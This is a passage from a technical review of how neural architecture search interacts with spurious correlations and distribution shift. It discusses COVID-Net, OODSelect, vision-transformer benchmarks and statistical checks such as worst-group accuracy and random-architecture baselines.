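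In *COVIDGR dataset and COVID-SDNet methodology for predicting COVID-19* (2020), Tabik, Sevillano-García and colleagues tested the released version of COVID-Net on 852 X-rays from Granada, half of them positive. The model labelled nearly all the X-rays positive and scored 49.8%. A newer model did better on the same images, scoring 73.6% in an external test reported in *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring* (2025).

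Networks designed by hand failed too, so these failures don't show that automated design made COVID-Net more dependent on spurious cues. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a standard network on similarly assembled data, and it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from another source. The drop was no smaller for two simpler models. The researchers also swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images, and the predictions shifted as they would if the network used the markers as a cue. The choice of architecture may matter little when an image's source predicts its label almost perfectly.

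The Granada study contains one reversal between architectures. COVID-Net had led ResNet-50 by 2.7 points on COVIDx, but when Tabik and colleagues retrained it on their own X-rays, all from the same equipment, it reached 67.8%, compared with 74.3% for ResNet-50. This resembles the test of retraining a search winner on data without the cue, and it suggests that COVID-Net's lead on COVIDx was a poor guide to how well its design could learn the disease.

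The comparison between COVID-Net and ResNet-50 was not quite equal, however. COVID-Net's released files required a third class, so Tabik and colleagues added pneumonia images from COVIDx to its training data. They kept COVID-Net's original training settings but fitted ResNet-50 to the two-class task. COVID-Net's accuracy also varied by about 6 points between runs. Retraining the other candidates from generative synthesis, the automated search behind COVID-Net, with the same data and settings would show whether the search had rejected a better design.

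## Whether validation accuracy still ranks architectures correctly after a shift

COVID-Net beat ResNet-50 on the images its designers had collected but lost to it on X-rays from Granada. Such reversals may be rare. In comparisons of large numbers of networks, those with higher in-distribution accuracy are usually more accurate on shifted data too. If this pattern were reliable, a search that selects by validation score would still find the best candidate architecture, even if every candidate lost accuracy in deployment.

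### Accuracy on the line

In the best-known early test, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but networks that had done better on the original test set generally did better on the new one. NASNet and PNASNet, both found by architecture search, stayed near the top. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures, not to overfitting on a test set that the field had reused for years.

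ImageNetV2 is a weak test for spurious cues, though, because Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original distribution. If most cows in ImageNet stand on grass, most cows in ImageNetV2 probably do too.

In 2021 Miller, Taori and colleagues compared networks under many other shifts and named the pattern accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state it as a condition that every network $f$ in a collection must meet:

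$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q(f))\right| \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\text{acc}_P$ is in-distribution accuracy, $\text{acc}_Q$ is shifted accuracy, $a$ is a fixed number and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches differences between accuracies close to 100%, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. If $a$ is 2, a network with 84% in-distribution accuracy has a shifted accuracy of about 69%, and one with 97.7% has about 84%. Both networks lose accuracy but keep their order, which would reverse if $a$ were negative.

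Relying on a spurious cue should move a network off this line, because it raises accuracy before the shift and lowers it afterwards. Many researchers have therefore taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice.

For architecture search, this evidence is weaker than it looks. A collection that runs from old, inaccurate networks to recent, accurate ones will show a strong correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy because the networks differ so much in general ability. But a search has to choose between candidates that are nearly equal. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across a varied collection, and the in-distribution accuracy of the search candidates varies only a fifth as much. If the scatter around the fitted line stays the same, the correlation among the candidates is about 0.38.

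Later work also found exceptions. Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that on some real datasets, validation accuracy has a weak or even negative correlation with accuracy after a shift once the collection of networks is diverse enough. Salaudeen and colleagues then asked whether a strong correlation over a whole dataset could hide the opposite pattern in part of it.

### Subsets in which better networks do worse

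Suppose three networks classify 1,000 pictures from a wildlife camera at a new site, 700 taken by day and 300 at night. The accuracies are invented:

| Network | In-distribution | New site, day | New site, night | New site, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 45% | 69.5% |
| C | 85% | 70% | 50% | 64% |

Over all the pictures, the order at the new site matches the original order. At night it is exactly reversed.

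Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, looks for such subsets without knowing which pictures came from the night. It needs only each network's in-distribution accuracy and a record of which shifted examples each network classified correctly. Let $s_j$ be 1 if example $j$ belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. For a chosen subset size $S$, the program solves

$$\min_{s} \ \operatorname{corr}\left(\text{acc}_P,\ \text{acc}_Q^{\,s}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

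where $\text{acc}_Q^{\,s}$ is accuracy on the subset and both accuracies go through $\Phi^{-1}$ first. Trying every subset would take far too long. The program instead lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adjusts the values by gradient descent and adds a penalty if their total strays from $S$.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task, varying the architecture, the starting weights and the training settings. They then looked for the largest subset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The table also gives Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, depends only on the order of the networks:

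| Shifted data | Examples | Share in the subset | Correlation, all → subset | Rank correlation, all → subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 → −0.46 | 0.84 → −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 → −0.96 | 0.90 → −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 → −0.62 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 → −0.33 | 0.61 → −0.43 |
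| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 → −0.54 | 0.81 → −0.28 |
| Wildlife at another camera site | 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 → −0.40 | 0.60 → −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 → −0.30 | 0.67 → 0.35 |

Rank correlation is more relevant to a search than ordinary correlation, because a search uses only the order of the scores. On the sketches and the slides from hospital 5, rank correlation stayed positive even in the selected subset. A few unusual networks may have made the ordinary correlation negative there, while most pairs kept their order. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions don't depend on which correlation they use, but the conclusions for these two subsets do depend on that choice.

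Over all the wildlife pictures, the rank correlation is only 0.60, which is weaker support for selecting by validation score than the ordinary correlation of 0.89 suggests. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the network with the better in-distribution accuracy would also be better at the new site in about 71% of pairs. A search would therefore often choose the worse of two networks, even without singling out a subset.

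A negative correlation doesn't show how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose network A is 1 point less accurate than network B on 77% of the X-rays and 10 points more accurate on the rest. A leads by about 1.5 points overall, so a hospital that sees the same mix of patients should choose A unless errors in the larger group are more serious. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the result more strongly in an interview with Jarvis, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That may happen, but a correlation of −0.3 or −0.5 describes a tendency across hundreds of networks, and there can be many exceptions.

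### Whether the selection creates the reversal

OODSelect searches for the most negative correlation, so some of its success could be luck. Among tens of thousands of examples, it can easily find some on which a particular set of good networks happened to fail.

To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples using 60% of the networks, tuned the selection on another 20% and measured the final correlation on the remaining 20%. Luck specific to the first group would not have carried over to the last. In a stricter test on the X-rays, the first and last groups came from different families of architecture, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The strength of the correlation changed, but the reversal remained. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation (0.84 for a subset of 55,000 X-rays), so splitting the data does not by itself produce a reversal.

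Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the reversals. The comparison for each selected subset was an equally large set of the examples that the most networks got wrong. For the X-rays and the comments, these hardest examples had correlations of 0.84 and 0.98, so difficulty does not explain those reversals. For the wildlife pictures, the hardest examples had a correlation of −0.22, compared with −0.40 for the selected ones, and for VLCS the values were −0.23 and −0.33. With standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18, neither difference is reliable. At hospital 5, selecting the 2,500 hardest slides reversed the order, with a rank correlation of −0.74, while the 2,500 slides that OODSelect chose had a rank correlation of 0.26.

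Wrong labels could also cause a reversal. Suppose some labels in a two-class task are wrong, and network A recognises the true class 90% of the time and network B 70% of the time. On the mislabelled pictures, A scores 10% and B scores 30%, because A more often gives the correct answer, which doesn't match the label. A program that gathered these pictures would find that better networks do worse on them. New networks would show the same pattern, so splitting the networks would not protect against this.

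Another of the researchers' experiments is evidence against wrong labels as the main explanation. They tested vision-language models, which can classify pictures from written descriptions without training on the dataset. On the selected subsets, the models that did better on the original data also did better on the shifted examples, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00 across five tasks. Wrong labels should have lowered the better vision-language models' scores too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what networks learned from the original training data, as it would if they had learned a spurious cue. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show that vision-language models are robust, since both sets of pictures may have been equally new to them, or equally familiar.

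They held out networks but measured each reversal on the same examples that the program had chosen to show it, so the result doesn't establish that the next 1,000 X-rays from the same hospital would contain a similar group. To test that, researchers would need a rule for recognising the group, such as a diagnosis. They could derive it from half of the shifted examples and measure the correlation on the other half.

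It is only partly clear what the X-rays in the subset have in common. A category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) appears in 68% of them, compared with 61% of all the shifted X-rays, and the two groups also differ in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. The proportion of X-rays without any finding is almost the same in both, at 39% and 38%, so the program did not simply collect one class. But the pleural conditions are only slightly more common in the subset, so they can't define it. For ordinary photographs, the researchers asked language and vision models to describe what the subsets had in common, but the answers, such as "extreme weather conditions", were not consistent enough to rely on.

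The experiments make luck an unlikely explanation for the X-ray and comment results, which also come from the largest subsets relative to their datasets, but they do not identify the cue. In an early version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of example. In the published version, they wrote that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

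### Three thousand vision transformers

OODSelect's models differ in pretraining and training settings as well as architecture. The benchmark in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* is closer to an actual search. It contains 1,000 randomly chosen vision transformers from each of three search spaces, called Tiny, Small and Base, which differ in the size of their networks. The candidates vary in the following respects:

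- the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers represent each patch of the picture
- the number of layers
- the number of attention heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side in a layer
- the width of the fully connected part of each layer

The researchers tested all 3,000 architectures on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on eight shifted datasets. The choice of architecture mattered more on the shifted data. On ordinary pictures, the gap between the best and worst architectures in a search space was 1.06 points in Tiny, 2.25 in Small and 0.56 in Base. On the shifted data, the average gap was 3.81, 4.86 and 2.74 points, and for one shift it reached 11.85. The gap also grew as the researchers made blur, noise and similar damage more severe.

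Validation accuracy can still pick the right candidate when the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy is wide. The researchers compared the rankings under the two measures using Kendall's τ and describe the agreement as "not very high". It was strongest for ImageNet-P, whose pictures differ least from the originals, and relatively low for the other seven datasets.

They also divided the Small networks into 30 groups by number of parameters and took the one with the best ordinary accuracy from each. These 30 networks generally fell short of the best shifted accuracy available at their size. Selecting by ordinary accuracy therefore sacrificed some shifted accuracy, but this doesn't show that it does worse than choosing an architecture at random, because a network can fall short of the best and still beat most of the others.

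Part of the disagreement could come from the narrow range of ordinary scores. If exactly one of two networks is right on 5% of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.1 points. All 1,000 candidates in the Base space lie within 0.56 points of one another, so the order of many pairs will be due to chance. A ranking with this much noise can't agree closely with any other ranking, whatever causes the shift.

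Training-free search did little better. The researchers compared seven training-free scores with two very simple measures, the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations. On average, parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.36 with performance on the shifted data. The best training-free score, DSS, which its developers designed for vision transformers, reached 0.34:

| Shifted dataset | Parameter count (τ) | DSS (τ) |
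|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-P, slight changes to each picture | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet-C, blur, noise, weather and digital damage | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, black-and-white sketches | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Stylized ImageNet, pictures redrawn in other styles | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool common classifiers | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-O, detection of unfamiliar objects | 0.36 | 0.35 |
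| ImageNet-D, generated pictures with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials | −0.08 | −0.07 |

A τ of 0.36 means that, ignoring ties, the larger network did better in 68% of pairs, while 0.34 corresponds to 67%. The advantage is tiny, and the results vary widely between datasets and search spaces. The more important result is that an elaborate score predicts no better than a parameter count. Parameter count also predicted ordinary accuracy better than every training-free score, at 0.46 against 0.42 for DSS, so these scores are weak guides even without a shift. These results don't show that parameter count predicts shifted accuracy better than the validation accuracy of trained networks does.

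On ImageNet-D, larger networks did slightly worse than smaller ones. The dataset contains generated images selected because they were hard for existing models, and some are distorted or show an object in an impossible place. That difficulty may have changed the ranking. But ImageNet-A also contains pictures chosen to fool classifiers, and parameter count predicted accuracy there better than anywhere else, so difficulty doesn't always change a ranking.

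In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, each of the 3,000 networks inherits its weights from one of three supernets instead of being trained separately. The researchers cite earlier work in which inherited weights performed as well as separately trained ones, but even if average accuracy is the same, the ranking could differ, especially among candidates this close together. The rankings therefore may not apply to the networks that engineers would retrain and deploy.

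A smaller experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained several versions of a standard vision transformer separately on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on artistic renditions. Increasing the embedding dimension from 768 to 840 raised accuracy on the renditions from 41.6% to 48.3%, while adding four layers instead lowered it to 37.8%. This agrees with the benchmark, where embedding dimension was generally the best predictor of shifted accuracy among the design choices. But a gain of almost 7 points from a 9% wider network is surprisingly large, and the researchers report one result per design, so the experiment needs repeating with several random seeds.

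### The same architectures under attack

The rankings agree much more closely in another benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201, which Wu, Liu and colleagues built from the NAS-Bench-201 search space (*Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, 2024). The search space has 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are distinct, and the researchers trained each distinct cell separately, three times on each of three image datasets. The shift is an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range in whatever way causes the most errors. Unlike blur or fog, it targets a particular network's weaknesses.

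Wu and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures. They compared their results on CIFAR-10 with an earlier benchmark by Jung and colleagues, who had trained the same architectures in the ordinary way. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy under attack:

| Training | One-step attack | Stronger, repeated attack |
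|---|---|---|
| On attacked pictures | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Ordinary | 0.891 | 0.322 |

Clean accuracy ranked the architectures almost perfectly with adversarial training, but with ordinary training it was a poor guide to their ranking under the stronger attack. The architectures were the same, so whether validation accuracy predicts the order after a shift depends heavily on how the networks are trained. The poor match under ordinary training may also arise because a strong attack can reduce these networks to almost no accuracy, and the order of scores near zero means little.

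Wu and colleagues also measured how much robustness a search loses when it selects architectures by clean accuracy. They ran each search method 100 times, with 150 architectures per run. Local search repeatedly tries small changes to the best design so far. When it selected by clean accuracy, the architectures it found averaged 47.8% accuracy under the stronger attack. That was only 0.3 points below the 48.1% average it reached when it selected by accuracy under that attack. The architecture with the best average robustness scored 48.2%.

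This is good evidence that a search can select on unshifted data and still find a nearly ideal architecture for shifted data. But the networks had already trained on attacked images. The equivalent for spurious cues would be to train every candidate on images with varied backgrounds, then select by accuracy on images with familiar backgrounds. Most searches described so far did not include such training.

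### Change over time

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, July 2026) compares architectures on three tasks whose data change over the years. The first is to predict the recorded sex of American high-school students from 37,921 portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The second is to predict star ratings from product reviews written between 2014 and 2023, and the third is to assign subjects to scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025.

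For each cutoff date, the researchers trained a network on all data up to that date and tested it on every period before and after. Entry $M_{ij}$ of the resulting table is the performance of a network trained on data up to period $i$ and tested on period $j$, so entries with $j$ greater than $i$ measure performance on future data. For the portraits, they compared 12 networks from four families (fully connected, convolutional, residual and vision transformer) with nine pretrained image encoders. They froze the encoders' weights and trained only a final layer on top. They averaged the results over five random seeds for the portraits and three for the text tasks.

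Networks that learned detailed, local features had the highest accuracy on familiar periods and lost it fastest on later ones. The pretrained encoders started lower and declined more slowly. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features that best separate the classes in one period, which often change the most. In the portraits, hairstyles and clothing are plausible examples. A hairstyle that reliably indicates a student's sex in 1950 may indicate little in 1975, which makes it a spurious cue for a network that has to work in both years.

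A network can lose accuracy faster than another and still rank above it. If one network falls from 97% to 90% and another from 90% to 87%, the first loses more than twice as much and is still the better choice. The order changes only if the first network's accuracy falls below the second's before engineers retrain or replace it.

The encoders also had an advantage unrelated to their architecture. Their developers pretrained them on large outside collections, which probably included photographs from the decades treated as the future in this test. A fair comparison of designs would give every network the same pretraining, or none. The comparison among the four families trained only on the portraits is therefore more relevant to architecture search than the comparison with the encoders.

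### A changed ranking and its cause

Suppose a search compares two networks. A scores 94% on the validation set and B scores 92%, but after a shift A scores 70% and B 76%. Validation accuracy was a bad guide, and engineers who expect that shift should choose B. The four numbers don't reveal why A lost its lead, and several explanations fit them equally well:

| Possible cause | Would varied backgrounds in training help A? |
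|---|---|
| A relied on backgrounds that no longer match the label | Probably |
| The new pictures are blurred, and A needs fine detail to recognise the animal | No |
| A's inherited supernet weights happened to suit the validation pictures | Not reliably, and retraining both networks separately might restore A's lead |

In the second case, the blur hides a core feature that A relied on. The vision-transformer benchmark may contain a similar effect, because its paper attributes the advantage of wider networks to their use of fine image detail. If that explanation is right, some architectures rank higher after a shift because they extract more information, not because they avoid a spurious cue.

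Pictures can be harder to classify because of a spurious cue, so finding that a shifted dataset is harder doesn't rule one out. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) introduces a confusion score, which estimates how strongly the patterns networks learned in training point to a wrong class in a given picture. Shifted datasets had higher average scores than ordinary test data, and the larger share of confusing pictures explained much of the drop in accuracy. Some pictures are confusing because of a spurious cue, such as a sea background that suggests a ship, while others contain weaker hints of several classes.

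An unchanged ranking doesn't rule out a spurious correlation either. In the cow and camel example, the network that used the background would still rank first at a second site where the background matched the animal almost as often, and the result would look like accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about large benchmarks. When the training and test data come from the same society, both may contain the same association, such as one between occupation and gender, so a model that relies on it keeps its high average accuracy but fails on people who don't fit the pattern.

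## Checks that reveal reliance on a spurious cue

An architecture that wins the search but loses its lead in deployment may have relied on a spurious cue, but luck or blurred images can also cause the loss. Engineers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time: the examples, the environment, the cue or the architecture. The table compares seven checks against the five causes of a lost lead, assuming that engineers have retrained every network from scratch. "Yes" means the check exposes the cause, and "mixed" means a bad result could also have other causes.

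| Check | Selection noise | Repeated reuse | Supernet misranking | Shared spurious cue | Harder inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the same distribution | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Holdout from an unseen environment | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Shuffling a suspected cue | No | No | No | Yes, for that cue | No |
| Worst-group accuracy | No | No | No | Yes, if the groups record the cue | No |
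| Random-architecture baseline | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed, on shifted data | Mixed, on shifted data |
| Repeated searches in different environments | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Monitoring after deployment | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed | Mixed |

### Fresh data and unseen environments

To check for luck, engineers compare the winner with a baseline on new examples from the same distribution, collected after the search or set aside before it. If a 3-point gain shrinks to 1 point, selection noise or reuse of the validation set probably accounted for the rest. The precision of this comparison depends on how often exactly one of the two networks is right. If this happens on 8% of 4,000 pictures, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the sample is large enough to confirm a gain of 2 points but not one of half a point.

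Testing on fresh examples doesn't remove the effect of luck in training. *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search* (2022) reports that accuracy can depend a lot on the random seed and the training-validation split, especially among good architectures. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 32 random architectures from the DARTS search space with two seeds, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings was only 0.48. Engineers should therefore retrain the winner and the baseline several times before comparing them.

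A network that relies on a shared cue passes this check, so engineers also need to test in an environment that played no part in the search, such as another hospital or camera site. They have to hold out the whole environment, not random pictures from every site. If the winning architecture keeps its lead on new data from the familiar sites but loses it at the new site, the change of environment is the likely cause. The test can't distinguish a cue that no longer works from harder inputs, and it misses any cue that still works at the new site. A good average can also hide a group of examples on which the winner does worse, as Salaudeen and colleagues found with OODSelect.

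Testing a model in one new environment provides limited evidence. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the methods that best reduced reliance on spurious cues on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

If no second environment is available, engineers can sometimes build a shifted test set from the data they have. *SpurBreast* (Won, 2025) divided breast MRI scans so that a recorded feature, such as the patient's ethnicity, was correlated with tumours in the training and validation sets but not in the test set. A network that uses the feature should then score much lower on the test set than on the validation set. This check works only for recorded features.

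### When an environment stops being a holdout

Suppose engineers test 20 finalists on 400 pictures from an unseen site and pick the best. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 80% there, each score has a standard error of 2 points, and with independent errors the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. More pictures would reduce this excess, but the chosen architecture might still rely on something peculiar to that site. Because the engineers used the site to choose an architecture, it has become validation data. This would be true even if they had learned only whether each candidate beat the best so far.

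Choosing an architecture by its accuracy at another site can still be a good idea, as long as a further site is reserved for the final test. With four sites, engineers can also run the search four times, leaving out a different site each time and testing the winner there. The average result estimates how well the search procedure works in a new environment, but not how well the architecture they finally deploy will do.

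Methods designed to avoid spurious cues have a similar problem. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that need no group labels during training. It found that these methods still rely on unrealistic assumptions about the validation data used to select models, and that the choice of shifts in those data could change how well each method performed. For example, a validation set with many cows on sand helps engineers reject networks that rely on grass, but they would have to know beforehand that grass was the problem.

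### Testing a known cue

If engineers suspect that a network uses the background to identify animals, they can cut the animals out of the test pictures and paste each one onto a randomly chosen background. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the network relied on the background, but accuracy may also fall because the pasted pictures look unnatural. As a control, the engineers can swap backgrounds only between pictures of the same kind of animal, which leaves the correlation intact. The extra fall with random backgrounds is then due to the background cue.

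This test needs no new environment, but it requires a way to change only the cue. That is easy for a hospital's tag on an X-ray and hard for a patient's age. Engineers should also confirm that the cue predicted the label in the collected data, to rule out feature contamination.

For cues that they could add to an image, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used the spurious score, a measure related to the background-follow rate:

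$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the cue, $x + c$ is the same image with cue $c$ added, and $j$ is the class that the cue accompanied in training. Suppose a network assigns 400 X-rays to classes other than $j$, and adding a tag moves 352 of them to $j$. The score is 352/400 = 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and cue they tested.

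### Worst-group accuracy and its cost

Engineers can test for reliance on a known cue by sorting pictures into groups by label and cue, without editing them. For example, pictures of cows and camels on grass or sand form four groups. The lowest of the four groups' accuracies is called the worst-group accuracy. A low value suggests that the model relies on the background but doesn't prove it, since the animals in that group's pictures may be harder to see. The retraining test can distinguish between these explanations.

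*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shows that an overall average can hide much lower accuracy in some groups. It describes a network trained to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images had different tints. In the 1,000 training and validation images, the tint matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. The network's accuracy was 99.0% on the validation set but 55.3% on test images where tint and diagnosis were unrelated, and 9.2% in the worst group.

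The validation set had 200 images, with only two in each of the rare groups. The network classified both images correctly in one rare group and both incorrectly in the other. Its average accuracy over the four groups was therefore 75%, almost 20 points above the result on the test set.

For a group with 200 examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

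or 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. Halving the error would take 800 examples. If the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures and the two animals are equally common, each rare group makes up 2.5% of the collection. Engineers would then need about 8,000 random pictures to get 200 in each rare group, and 32,000 to get 800.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a network is right on all ten examples, the estimated standard error is zero, but a network with a true accuracy of 75% has a 6% chance of the same score. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) also found that, for patient subgroups, simple standard-error intervals were too narrow and the power to detect differences fell sharply as subgroups became more specific.

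Taking the lowest measured accuracy across groups biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If four groups each have 200 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 77% on average. Choosing the candidate with the highest minimum then biases that candidate's estimate upward.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured these effects in searches for better language-model prompts. The statistics of picking the best candidate are the same for prompts as for architectures. In toxic-comment detection, with comments grouped by the identity they mentioned, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. To estimate the gain from luck alone, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times and subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage. The best prompt in each resample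 still gained 2.7 points on average, more than the 1.9 points observed in the actual search.

Dividing examples into more groups makes real gains harder to detect. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, 17 of 22 optimised prompts showed a significant gain across all the examples together. When Marchenko and Somov divided the same examples into ten random groups, none of the prompts showed a significant worst-group gain. Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement. In a test across six languages, accuracy was originally lowest on Amharic, and one prompt raised it by 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points. Engineers should report each group's accuracy as well as the minimum.

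Worst-group accuracy also misses cues that the group labels don't cover. For example, a network could do equally well on grass and sand but still rely on a photographer's watermark. Nguyen and colleagues found that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't capture all the spurious correlations in the data.

### Looking for unknown cues

Explanation methods, which try to show what a prediction depends on, might seem a good way to find cues that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by planting a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of the training images. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and compared networks that relied on a cue with normal ones. They tested three kinds of explanation:

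- feature attribution, which marks the most influential pixels on a map
- concept activation, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies
- training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction

When the researchers knew about the tag, attribution maps did highlight it, but they often did so even when the network ignored the tag. The table gives the results for dog breeds. Each number is the average similarity between the maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical:

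| Attribution method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An engineer who looked at these maps could easily mistake a normal network for one that relied on a spurious cue. The difference was clearer for the hand X-rays, at 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for those that didn't.

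Unknown cues were harder still to detect. Concept activation revealed a cue only if the user supplied it as a concept, and even then it had trouble with the blur. The researchers also compared attribution maps from reliant and normal networks on images without the tag. The maps differed for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer usually has no normal network for comparison, and a different map doesn't reveal which cue is missing from the image.

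Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject these networks. Among participants warned about spurious cues, only those who used concept activation rejected them, with a median rating of 2.

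*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a common way to compare them. More recent systems try to name the cue automatically. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested one on sound recordings with five planted correlations, four of which the networks had learned to use. The system described three of these precisely but identified the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for networks that had not learned a shortcut. These results are much better than those from 2022, but the test was small, with only five planted sounds.

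*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for cues inside a trained image network without using labels for them. Suppressing the concepts it found raised worst-group accuracy substantially on Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity photographs. This improvement is stronger evidence than a plausible saliency map, because it shows that the concepts affected the network's errors. But researchers already knew the main cue in both datasets, so they could tell whether the method had succeeded.

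Another method, in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), flags features that strongly influence a prediction but rarely occur with the class in unbiased data. The paper gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The result depends on which images are used to measure co-occurrence. If 95% of the cows in those images stood on grass, the method would not flag grass as a spurious cue for cows.

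Other tests show why a search for cues can miss them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tried to recover groups by clustering attribution maps. This worked almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness, but failed when it was a person's gender. For the tissue images, the clusters captured a black bar that appeared in only one class, but missed the tint. Fully automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers had to inspect the clusters by hand.

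Engineers can also train a very simple model to find which features predict the labels. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) warns that such a model finds only the dominant cues, while a large language network may learn thousands. The network may therefore rely on a cue that the simple model misses. All these methods are most useful for listing possible spurious cues, which engineers can then test by shuffling. Testing in an unseen environment remains essential because it can expose a cue that nobody has identified.

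### Random architectures and repeated searches

None of these tests shows whether the search is to blame, because a random architecture might rely on the cue just as much. Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image collections. They took eight random architectures from each method's search space, trained them in the same way as eight search winners, and calculated the relative improvement:

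$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_m - \mathrm{Acc}_r}{\mathrm{Acc}_r}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the search winners and $\mathrm{Acc}_r$ that of the random architectures. Only one of the eight methods, PDARTS, had a positive value on all five datasets. The shared training recipe was important because changing it shifted accuracy by more than 3 points, far more than any search gained on CIFAR-10. On the task of telling real faces from photographs and masks, *NAS-FAS* (2020) found that a gradient-based search consistently beat random sampling in four search spaces.

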